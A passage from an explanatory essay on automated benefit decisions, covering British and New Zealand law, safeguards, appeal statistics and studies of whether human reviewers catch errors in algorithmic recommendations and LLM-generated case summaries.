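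The Act may change less for benefit offices than the headlines suggest. British legislation already let computers make many social security decisions if an official was responsible for operating them, and the old Article 22 had an exception for decisions authorised by law. The new permission matters more to private companies and to public bodies without such legal authority.

Organisations had little time to prepare. According to DLA Piper (2026), the government made the commencement regulations on 29 January, a week before they took effect, while much of the guidance from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), was still missing. The ICO opened a consultation on draft guidance on 31 March. Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* gives 29 May as the closing date and reports that the draft covers when organisations may automate,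 which restrictions apply and which safeguards they need. Slaughter and May found the draft relatively dense, partly because it has to treat decisions that use special category data separately. Wiggin took its length as a sign that organisations still have a wide range of requirements to meet, despite the government's talk of a "more permissive framework".

### New Zealand's general power

New Zealand went further for welfare benefits. Its *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* gives the Ministry of Social Development a general power to approve an automated system "to make any decision, exercise any power, comply with any obligation" under specified provisions, with appropriate safeguards. The bill's explanatory note defines an automated decision as one made without substantial human involvement.

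Parliament debated the bill under urgency, which skips the select committee and the public's chance to comment there. The bill passed its third reading on 29 May 2026, according to the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026). The governor-general gave assent on 4 June, according to New Zealand Parliament. The main provisions took effect on 1 July. Those on children who turn 18 followed on 4 September, and those on medical evidence are due on 30 November.

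Louise Upston, the minister responsible, gave speed, consistency and fewer errors as reasons for automating decisions. She said the ministry would automate straightforward decisions that need no discretion, which would give case managers more time to help people into work. The government stresses that the systems are not generative AI.

Officials had another reason for the law, but much of the passage that describes the problem in the ministry's impact statement is blacked out, mostly to protect legal advice. According to the readable parts, the ministry was already using discretionary powers to suspend and cancel benefits automatically, although it had clear legal authority to automate only its treatment of some child support payments. The law therefore seems to have given an existing practice clear legal authority as well as making room for new ones. The Labour politician Helen White complains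 in Crimp's *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions* that the redactions made it very hard to know what the bill was for.

### What the New Zealand safeguards cover

Before 2026, the Ministry of Social Development had to meet statutory conditions for automated decisions, but these applied only to limited uses. According to the ministry's *Official Information Act request* (2025), a system had to be under the ministry's control and reasonably reliable, and a person had to be available to make the decision instead. Staff could replace an automated decision with one that was better for the client, and clients kept their usual rights of review and appeal. The new Act broadens the safeguards. According to the disclosure statement for the ministry's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), it sets in law what must be considered in the ministry's Automated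 Decision-Making Standard and requires the ministry to also consult the Human Rights Commissioner about the standard.

The current Standard appears in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026). The ministry must test a system for accuracy and bias before launch, monitor it in proportion to the risk and check its compliance at least every three years. If staff can't sufficiently reduce a bias, they must put a person back into the process. The Standard also sets conditions for automating discretionary decisions. Somebody must identify the legal risks, and the manager accountable for the process may then accept them. These conditions are hard to reconcile with the minister's assurance, three weeks later, that automation would be for decisions without discretion.

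Critics objected to the breadth of the power. The Green Party (2026) argued that a computer can't judge whether the rules fit a family's situation, and pointed to Robodebt, Australia's automated debt scheme. RNZ (2025) reported that the Law Society had opposed an earlier expansion because decisions on sanctions can require evaluative judgement. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner (2025) had asked the ministry to review its Standard before that expansion. The ministry reports that the Commissioner's office supported the stronger safeguards in 2026 but remained concerned about the general power.

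CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) makes two further objections. The first is that the ministry can change its Standard whenever it likes. This overstates the problem, because the ministry must consult and publish, though it does not need parliament's approval for a change. The second is that a system designed to save money will put pressure on the ministry to refuse people. The ministry's figures partly support this. It expects net savings of NZ$158 million over five years from the new law and an earlier one together, but attributes only about NZ$20.5 million to the new law, all from one rule about children who turn 18.

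Under the old practice, if a caregiver did not answer the ministry's letter, the child stayed on the benefit until the end of the year. Now the software removes the child unless the caregiver confirms that the child is still in education and financially dependent. The conditions of entitlement are much the same. Some of the money saved will come from ending payments for young people who have left school, which the state should not have been making, and some from ending payments for pupils whose caregivers missed a letter. The Ministry of Social Development's *Instrument amending Welfare Programmes* (2026) extended related changes to nine welfare programmes from 4 September.

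Annual reviews work similarly. A second New Zealand Gazette notice approved automated reviews of two benefits for people who care for other people's children. The software continues the payment if the client confirms online that nothing has changed, and suspends it if the client does not reply in time. For most benefits, cancellation follows after eight weeks without a response. If the client reports a change, a member of staff assesses it. The software therefore handles the simplest replies, but it also handles clients who do not reply, and these may include people in hospital or in crisis. The law provides exceptions and extensions for some of them, but clients usually have to get in touch to receive an extension.

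Social Security Scotland automates decisions only where the outcome favours the client, according to mygov.scot. If an application for the Scottish Child Payment meets the criteria, the computer makes the award. If it doesn't, the case leaves the automated process. A specialist RNZ interviewed in 2025 saw no problem with a New Zealand tool for renewing unemployment benefits, as long as it worked this way.

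### From notice to redress

Suppose Marta's department adopts the British model, and its software refuses her on Monday without an officer's involvement. Five things then have to go right before she gets her money.

She first has to find out that there was a decision and that she can challenge it. New Zealand's Standard requires the ministry to tell each affected client the outcome, who is accountable for it, and how and by when to object. Work and Income, the ministry's benefit service, promises on its client page *Modernising our processes* to let people know when it has used automation. But she won't get this information if the letter goes to an old address.

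She then needs reasons, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice explained what these must contain, in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. She asked the credit agency how it had reached its result, relying on her right under EU data protection law to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

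The court held that the agency must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain that result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs her interest in access against the agency's interest in secrecy case by case. A national law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

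This requires an agency to say more about the individual than Coglianese and Lehr think American law requires. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), they argue that an agency can usually give adequate reasons by explaining its system's purpose, what data it uses and how well it performs. Such a letter would describe the matching software accurately but would not tell Marta why she was refused.

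Even the European standard might leave her unsure why she was refused. A letter saying "You would have qualified with an income below $2,400" shows her how a change in the data would change the result, but not that the department has added a second employer's wages. The court linked the explanation to a person's ability to contest the decision, so a letter that leaves out those wages arguably falls short. The right she would rely on also requires her to ask for the explanation. British courts are no longer bound by new judgments of the EU court, though they may take them into account.

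Next, somebody has to review the case. New Zealand's Standard requires a human reviewer who has the power to correct the decision and can look beyond the part that the software handled. An Australian case shows why the power to correct matters. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes a tool that has classified older people's need for care since November 2025. Many people who asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened were given a lower level of support, and the human assessors could not override the tool. When the article was published, the Senate had passed a bill to give them that power, but the lower house had yet to vote on it.

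If the review fails, Marta can appeal to a tribunal independent of the department. An appeal is usually her best chance of a full hearing, and also the slowest step. Organisations that handle personal data in Britain have also needed a complaints procedure since 19 June 2026, under the timetable in the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026). A complaint could help Marta get the matched record corrected, but that would not by itself overturn the refusal.

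The last step is redress. The department can fairly easily pay the supplement she missed. Undoing the late fees or an eviction is much harder, and she may need a separate legal claim or a compensation scheme for those.

### Who asks for a review

This argument depends on wrongly refused clients asking for a correction. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 10% of them appeal, and 60% of those appeals succeed. The department corrects 60 refusals, and 940 stand. Better reviewers would make little difference, because 900 wrongful refusals would stand even if every appeal succeeded. At a success rate of 60%, five in six of the wrongly refused clients would have to appeal for the department to correct half of its errors.

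Real figures are close to these. In 2023, private insurers running Medicare Advantage, part of America's public health insurance for older and disabled people, fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment. KFF, a health research organisation, calculated from federal data that patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and that insurers at least partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials. Insurers therefore reversed just under 10% of all denials at least partly.

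The British government has used similar numbers to defend its main disability benefit, Personal Independence Payment. By 2019 officials had made about 4 million decisions, of which claimants had appealed roughly 10% and tribunals had overturned roughly 5%. Ministers presented the 5% as reassuring. But some of the 4 million decisions gave claimants everything they asked for and no reason to appeal, so the share of dissatisfied claimants who appealed must have been higher than 10%. Claimants also had to ask the department to reconsider before going to a tribunal, and some with good cases probably gave up at that stage.

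A low appeal rate can mean that most refusals were right or that most people didn't object, and it is impossible to tell which from appeal figures alone. A high success rate is also ambiguous, because the denials that people appealed may have been weaker than the rest. If all denials had been as weak as the appealed ones, about four in five denials by Medicare Advantage insurers would have been wrong.

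An inspection suggests that they were wrong much less often. In 2022 the inspector general of the American health department reported on a random sample of 250 denials by the 15 largest insurers in one week of June 2019. Doctors and coding experts found that 13% of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. Appeals reverse nearly 10% of denials, but that does not show that review on request catches most errors. The figures come from different years, and many appeals succeed because the doctor sends a missing document, so the insurer may have been right to refuse the original file. Doctors also file many of these appeals for their patients, whereas few people who lose a housing supplement have a professional to appeal for them.

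Some departments don't know how many objections they receive. When someone asked New Zealand's ministry in 2025 how many complaints it had received about automated decisions, it replied that it did not sort complaints by topic and would have to read them all. It had found none through other channels but could not rule them out. In Australia, a Senate inquiry heard of 834 requests for internal review of the care tool's decisions. Nobody can judge from this figure how well the tool works without also knowing the total number of decisions and how many people went without care and said nothing.

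The problem is worst when a client's failure to reply triggers the decision. If her benefit stops because she did not answer a letter, she has to answer another to get it back. If she could not deal with the first because she was ill, had moved or could not read it, she may well miss the second for the same reason.

### Finding errors without waiting for clients

Supporters of automation can reply that a department can audit refusals without waiting for anyone to ask, as the American inspector general did, and that these audits are more productive when the decisions were made by software than when they were made by officers.

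Suppose the department refuses 20,000 applications a year and 1,000 of those refusals are wrong. If auditors check 400 refusals at random and spend 15 minutes on each, they will need 100 hours and should find about 20 wrongful refusals. The audit corrects fewer refusals than the 60 that clients would win on appeal, but it also lets the department estimate the error rate at about 5%, give or take two percentage points.

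If 12 of the 20 involve wages matched to the wrong person, the department can search its records for every refusal that depended on a close but inexact match. That search might return 1,500 files, which would take another 375 hours to check and should include about 600 of the wrongful refusals. An officer's misjudgements can't be found with such a search, so the department would have to read all 20,000 refusals. At 15 minutes each, that would take 5,000 hours, more than ten times as long.

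This is the best argument for the model, but it depends on how the auditors work. Rereading Marta's file would only repeat the software's mistake, so the auditors have to contact the client or the employer, at least for a sample of cases, which takes longer than 15 minutes. An audit also works best on errors with a common cause. Correcting the other 400 wrongful refusals in the example would still depend mainly on appeals.

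Checking automated decisions also takes staff. New Zealand's public service union, the Public Service Association, warns in *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) that job cuts have left the ministry unable to monitor its growing use of automation properly. The union has an interest in saying so, and its main example, a backlog that led to wrongly suspended payments, concerned a law change that people had processed, so it supports automation as much as it counts against it. Still, a ministry without enough staff to clear its paperwork is unlikely to have many to spare for random audits.

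Continuing payments would protect clients while they wait for a review. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required states to offer a hearing before they stopped welfare payments to people in need. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding a hearing. A department could apply the more generous *Goldberg* rule to every automated cut. If 100 clients appealed and each received $500 a month during a three-month review, the department would pay them $150,000. If 40 of them lost, $60,000 of that would have gone to people who weren't entitled to it, though the department might recover some of it.

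But if payments continue only for clients who request a review, the other 900 in the worked example get nothing. A department could instead keep paying until someone had tried to contact the client another way. If 5,000 clients a year did not reply to a review letter, a 15-minute phone call to each would take 1,250 hours, less than a year's work for one full-time officer. Calls would not reach everyone, and some clients would receive money they were not entitled to in the meantime, but officers would be spending their time on the cases where the software has no answer from the client.

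## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

When a government has an official review its software's output about a client, it relies on that official to notice when the software is wrong. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that people can't do this reliably. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Fourteen emphasise the official's discretion to depart from the software's recommendations. Seven call for "meaningful" oversight, but none defines the word precisely.

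According to Green, most studies find that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they ignore good advice and follow bad advice. He adds that an oversight rule makes a flawed system easier to defend. When critics worried about Allegheny County's child welfare score, the county replied that its supervisors had full discretion over which calls to investigate. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing as long as judges could decide how much weight to give them. If officials rarely correct such scores, their discretion does little to prevent errors, and they may still be blamed for the results.

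Green's evidence shows that people sometimes trust a system too much and sometimes override it when they shouldn't. Police in London believed that a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often depart from the recommendations of risk tools, typically to detain people recommended for release, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

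De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, suggest that the type of task may explain the difference. Research on automation bias has mostly used tasks with an answer that someone could check, such as finding a fault in an aircraft or diagnosing a patient. Research on *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a system's advice after seeing it make mistakes, has mostly used predictions of what people will do. A benefits office has both kinds of task. An officer can check whether the second wage belongs to Marta, but her risk score is partly a guess about her behaviour. If the pattern holds, officers will be too quick both to accept the false match and to doubt the score.

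### Experiments with advice that participants could reject

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then trained a "generic" version of the software, which used gender and nationality to predict who would do well, and a "fair" version that left them out.

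Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, seeing six facts about each person. Of these, 460 chose on their own, 474 saw grades from the fair version and 477 saw grades from the generic version. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate. All participants were paid according to how well one of the applicants they chose had performed.

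The professionals did not follow the software's advice very often, and they followed fair and discriminatory advice at the same rate. Even when the software graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the software, whichever version they had.

Even this weak influence changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals working without software somewhat favoured women and Germans. With the fair version, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. The generic version, which favoured men and Germans, led them to discriminate against women and Italians. Professionals' own stated preferences affected their choices about as much with either version as without software, so they added the software's bias to their own despite the warning.

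This is strong evidence against relying on reviewers to remove discrimination, but weaker evidence about whether they catch errors in a benefits file. The professionals had no documents to check and no rule that determined the right applicant. Their task was more like choosing who gets the last bed in a shelter than deciding whether Marta meets an income limit. They were also free to ignore the advice, whereas an officer may have to justify every override to a manager.

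In the first two experiments of Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), 605 and 904 people in the Netherlands judged teachers with the help of a prediction of each teacher's performance, which contradicted other evidence they were given. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The researchers took this as a lack of automation bias, but participants could have trusted both sources too much, so the result doesn't show that they checked the prediction well.

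The second experiment also tested *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more often when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This happened whether the advice came from software or human experts, so both could cause the same harm.

A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert. The result is encouraging if it means officials can learn to notice discrimination. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the scandal from other differences between civil servants and the public, and any such effect might fade as people forget the scandal.

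### Officials with real cases

A software fault in Allegheny County let De-Arteaga and colleagues study how officials deal with wrong scores in real cases. The county's call workers decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, a screening tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20. If the score for the estimated risk that a child will have to leave home reaches 18, the screen labels the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

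For a while, the live system wrongly recorded some facts about families as zero, so workers saw some scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, up to December 2017.

Workers investigated 66% of the cases that the screen labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory in error. They did better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families accepted more than half of the cases with scores that were too low for services, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the call workers had good reason to be suspicious.

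This is the best evidence here that officials can catch errors at work, and Green acknowledges it as an exception. But the workers were mainly good at noticing danger that the score had missed. They showed no such clear ability to spot scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, and even there 57% of the families with a false "mandatory" label still faced an investigation. An officer who reviews Marta's inflated risk score has to notice that it is too high, which the call workers did less well. De-Arteaga and colleagues also mention a study from Maryland in which judges discounted sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly too high but tended to accept mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. So whether people are better at catching scores that are too high or too low may depend on the job.

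The call workers had several advantages. They had heard the call and could open the family's records, which still contained the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who started after the launch would do as well.

A 2025 medical study gives some reason to doubt that human reviewers will catch the system's errors. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported how often doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in colonoscopies performed without AI. The rate was 28.4% before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, and other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall. Because the doctors were experienced, the study concerns the loss of an existing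 skill and doesn't cover people who never learned it.

Polish job centres are the clearest example of reviewers who almost never intervened. From 2014, a computer sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Clerks asked each client a set of questions and chose from fixed answers. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, the question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers. The computer put 2% of clients in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

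Clerks could change a profile, but they accepted the computer's choice in about 99.4% of cases, according to data discussed in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz, 2015). That figure limits how many errors they can have caught. If 5% of the profiles were wrong, changing 0.6% of them could have corrected at most 12% of the errors. If only 1% were wrong, it could have corrected up to 60%. Nobody knows the true error rate, and a clerk who disliked a result might also have gone back and chosen a different answer on the form, which would not count as an override.

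Other evidence suggests that many of the clerks didn't trust the system, although their behaviour looks like automation bias. In a government evaluation reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted to change the system. HIIG says the rules made it difficult to change a client's category. *How context matters* (2025), a later study, identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as influences on how the clerks oversaw the system. Training clerks to be more sceptical would have achieved little if they were already sceptical and the rules discouraged them from acting on their doubts. The government decided to abolish the system by the end of 2019.

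In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so they estimated it from differences between judges who handled similar cases. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

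The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events. Their results weaken Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but an oversight law normally gives all reviewers the same power.

The largest summary of experiments is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses occurred mainly in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better.

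A reviewer therefore seems to help most when the software performs worse than the reviewer, and a department has least reason to buy such software. The experiments predate today's models and cover tasks as different as sorting images and forecasting demand, so their average result is a poor guide to any one office. The average also reflects accuracy across all cases, so a wrongful refusal counts no more than any other error.

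The studies differ in how closely the work resembles a caseworker's.

| Study | Decision | What the reviewer could check | Real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Which of two strangers to hire or lend to | Six facts about each person | No |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | How to judge a teacher | Other evidence about the teacher | No |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Whether to investigate a report | The call and the family's records | Yes |
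| Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz | What help a jobseeker may apply for | The client's answers in an interview | Yes |
| Angelova, Dobbie and Yang | Whether to release a defendant | The court file and the hearing | Yes |

The Allegheny call workers' task is closest to triage, and the Polish clerks' task is closest to assessing a client. Comparing a matched wage with a payslip is different from both, since it has a definite answer and takes a few minutes. Officers who open the payslip may well be better at this comparison than these studies suggest.

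### How often an override has to be right

In the earlier example of 10,000 recommendations, officers corrected 200 of the 500 wrong ones (40%) but also overturned 285 right ones, so the number of errors rose from 500 to 585.

The review breaks even when officers create as many errors as they remove. They remove 200, so they can afford to overturn 200 of the 9,500 correct recommendations, which is about 2.1%. More generally, if *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that officers correct and *m* the share of right recommendations that they mistakenly overturn, review reduces errors only if

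*m* < *e* × *c* / (1 − *e*).

| Wrong recommendations | Break-even if officers correct 40% | Break-even if officers correct 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 10% | 20% |

Reviewing very accurate software is harder than reviewing poor software. If 1% of recommendations are wrong and officers correct 40% of those, their review reduces the total number of errors only if they overturn fewer than about one in 250 correct recommendations.

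At the break-even point, half of all overrides are right, whatever the values of *e* and *c*. A department that doesn't know how often its software is wrong can therefore still check a sample of overrides to see whether more than half improved the decision. In the example, 200 of 485 did, or 41%.

This treats all errors as equal. If a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a wrongful award, and so counts for three points instead of one, the result depends on which recommendations the officers review.

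| | If all 10,000 recommendations are refusals | If all 10,000 are approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without review | 500 × 3 = 1,500 | 500 |
| Errors that remain | 300 × 3 = 900 | 300 |
| Errors that officers add | 285 | 285 × 3 = 855 |
| Harm with review | 1,185 | 1,155 |
| Break-even rate of mistaken overrides | 6.3% | 0.7% |

Equally skilled officers reduce the harm by about a fifth when they review refusals, but more than double it when they review approvals. Overrides that turn refusals into awards reduce harm if more than a quarter of them are right, while those that turn awards into refusals do so only if more than three-quarters are right. This makes the American judges' record look worse, because their overrides tended to go in the harsher direction, where a mistake puts somebody in jail.

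The weight of three is an assumption. With these error rates, reviewing refusals is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as a wrongful award. Most people would probably accept that for Marta's rent, though perhaps not for a shelter with a fixed number of beds.

### Case files that software has written

The call workers in Allegheny could catch wrong scores partly because they had other sources of information. A reviewer who reads only a generated summary depends on the software for the evidence as well as the recommendation. The officer can check a false claim that appears in the summary, such as an invented second job, but if the summary omits Marta's covering letter, the officer cannot tell from it that the letter exists.

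Britain's Home Office tested such summaries on asylum claims in 2024. Its tool used a language model to condense interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the officials deciding the claims. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared 334 cases handled with the tool to 95 handled without it. Officials with summaries spent an average of 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing a transcript, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary.

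Technical specialists checked every summary before officials could use it. They found that 9% were inaccurate or lacked information, and withdrew those from the pilot. This was a sensible way to protect applicants, but it means the pilot didn't test whether officials would have noticed the faults. At the same fault rate, an office with 10,000 claims a year would get 900 faulty summaries.

Finding the errors would use up some of the saved time. The tool would save about 3,800 hours across 10,000 claims, all of which would be lost if specialists spent 23 minutes checking each summary against its transcript. The evaluation doesn't report how long the checks took, but they may have been slow because the summaries did not show where in the transcript a statement came from. Some officials said that having to search for the passage limited the time they saved. The designers had left out the references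 to keep the pilot simple and could add them.

Other results need care because the pilot was small. The Home Office reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, but only 26 people responded to the survey, so that is about six people. In a sample the department checked, the quality of decisions appeared similar with and without the tool. The 11 officials whom evaluators interviewed did not think the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people who rely too much on a tool may not realise it.

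The same pilots included a search tool that finds and summarises official information about conditions in applicants' countries. It saved an average of 37 minutes per case, and users said it gave enough information and references for 82% of queries. Officials still had to open the full document before relying on a summary, which gave them a second source to check it against. The transcript summaries made such a source harder to use.

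The legal status of these tools is disputed. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, a British immigration law information service, both tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider", whereas an index would only organise existing sources. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the tools, warns that a model may misinterpret interviews with people whose first language is not English, and that checking its output adds to officials' work. It also says no research shows that such tools improve productivity in this context. The pilot provides some evidence that they do, but it relied on officials' own records of their time.

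A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* said the summary tool was not yet in operational use. In *Asylum*, a written answer of 24 March, the minister Alex Norris (2026) again cited the time savings and described both tools as pilots.

A department could save time by having officers check only the software's least confident outputs. But a model's apparent confidence can depend on how engineers set it up. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight versions of the instructions. The versions were almost equally accurate, matching labels assigned by people between 68.2% and 70.3% of the time.

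Yorke then applied a hypothetical rule that sent any output with a confidence score below 0.99 to a person. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of the outputs, depending on the version. In an office with 10,000 files, it would send an officer between 90 and 4,100 of them.

In her figures, the rule flagged 36% of the outputs under the default instructions, and those contained about two-thirds of the labels that disagreed with the human coders. When the model had instructions to reason before answering, the rule flagged only about 11 outputs, which contained roughly 6 of the 378 disagreements. Part of this may be an artefact, because the score sometimes came from a word the model produced before its final answer. No officers took part, so the study doesn't show what they would have done with the flagged outputs. But a department that promises human review of uncertain cases should at least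 test whether its rule finds the errors.

Running several versions and reviewing only the cases where they disagree would also miss errors. All eight versions gave the same label to 191 questions that the human coders had labeled differently. Sometimes both readings were reasonable, but eight copies of the same model can also make the same mistake.

### Ways to improve the review

One well-studied remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the system's advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), alongside designs that made people wait for the advice or ask for it. Their 199 online participants chose which ingredients to replace in meals. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding an explanation did, but participants liked the most effective designs least.

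A smaller experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, *Who Goes First?* (2022), had a less encouraging result. Among 19 veterinary radiologists interpreting X-rays, those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first therefore raised both *c* and *m* in the formula, which could easily leave the number of errors unchanged or increase it. Reading X-rays resembles checking a file more than choosing ingredients does, but 19 vets are too few to settle the question. Deciding first is probably most useful for refusals, where wrongly overriding the system does less harm.

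A department can also **plant test errors** by adding files with recommendations it knows are wrong to officers' queues. Airports do this with baggage scanners, which sometimes show a fictional weapon. The practice addresses people's tendency to miss things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Officers whose software is nearly always right may miss its rare errors for the same reason.

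Seeing a system fail seems to help reviewers a little. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with a diagnostic system. Those who had seen the system fail during training checked its advice more carefully afterwards, but still not completely. Neither experiment involved benefits files, which take longer to read than an image.

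The stronger reason to plant test errors is to measure *c*, which a department can't calculate from ordinary records because nobody knows about the errors that officers missed. If the department plants 100 wrong refusals and officers catch 40, it can estimate their catch rate at 40%, give or take about 10 percentage points. It should use realistic errors, such as past cases of mistaken identity, and must make sure no planted decision reaches a client.

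**Audits of overrides** check whether officers are right when they override the software. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), an article on the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recommends clear guidelines on when to override, continuous monitoring, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance. The professionals who took part had asked for guidance and complained that they got no feedback. The recommendations are reasonable, but the experiment did not test them.

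The study of bail judges gives a better reason for audits. If one reviewer in ten is much better than the software and most of the rest are worse, a department could gain a lot by learning which reviewers are better. This would take time, because checking 50 overrides by one officer estimates the share that were right only to within about 14 percentage points. That is enough to identify very good and very bad reviewers, but not to rank the ones in between. The department also has to audit some of the recommendations that officers confirm, because otherwise an officer could avoid scrutiny by never disagreeing with the software.

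Reviewers would probably ask first for protected time, but the evidence that it helps is indirect. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which people relied more on automated advice under time pressure and on complex tasks, and they think having time to inspect the records helped the call workers. More time is unlikely to help much when rules discourage overrides, as they did in Poland, or when the relevant document is missing from the file.

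Giving every file more time also requires many staff hours. Spending 15 minutes on each of 10,000 recommendations takes 2,500 hours. If officers correct 200 errors, they spend 12.5 hours per correction, and in the worked example the department still has more errors than before.

Suppose instead that the department can identify 2,000 files that contain 400 of the 500 errors. Officers with the same skill correct 160 errors in 500 hours, or about three hours per corrected error, and mistakenly overturn 48 correct recommendations. The total falls from 500 errors to 388. Because a fifth of the recommendations they review are now wrong, the officers could make more mistakes before the review did more harm than good. The improvement depends on finding the right 2,000 files, and Yorke's results show how badly a plausible rule could fail to find them.

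Green proposes *institutional oversight*, which would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. The agency would also have to provide evidence that the proposed human review works and that the algorithm improves officials' decisions. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without democratic approval.

Marta's department could produce this evidence by taking 1,000 past applications, establishing the right answer for each with help from clients and employers, and dividing them at random between officers who see the software's recommendation and officers who do not. This would be slow, and officers who know they are in a test may read more carefully than usual. But the department would learn how many errors its officers catch and how many they add, and would have the same figures for officers working without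 the software.

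## Wrongful debts, fraud findings and cut payments

Some governments automate without running such a trial, and others run one and then change the process it tested. Both learn about the system's error rate from people who have already lost money. This section describes six failures documented by inquiries, courts, auditors and journalists, including what the software did, what officials did and how long it took for anyone to intervene.

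### Robodebt and income averaging

Australia pays most working-age benefits every fortnight and reduces them if the client earned money in that fortnight. Employers told the tax office only what they had paid each person over the year. For years, officers compared the two sets of figures and, when the figures differed, asked clients or employers for payslips.

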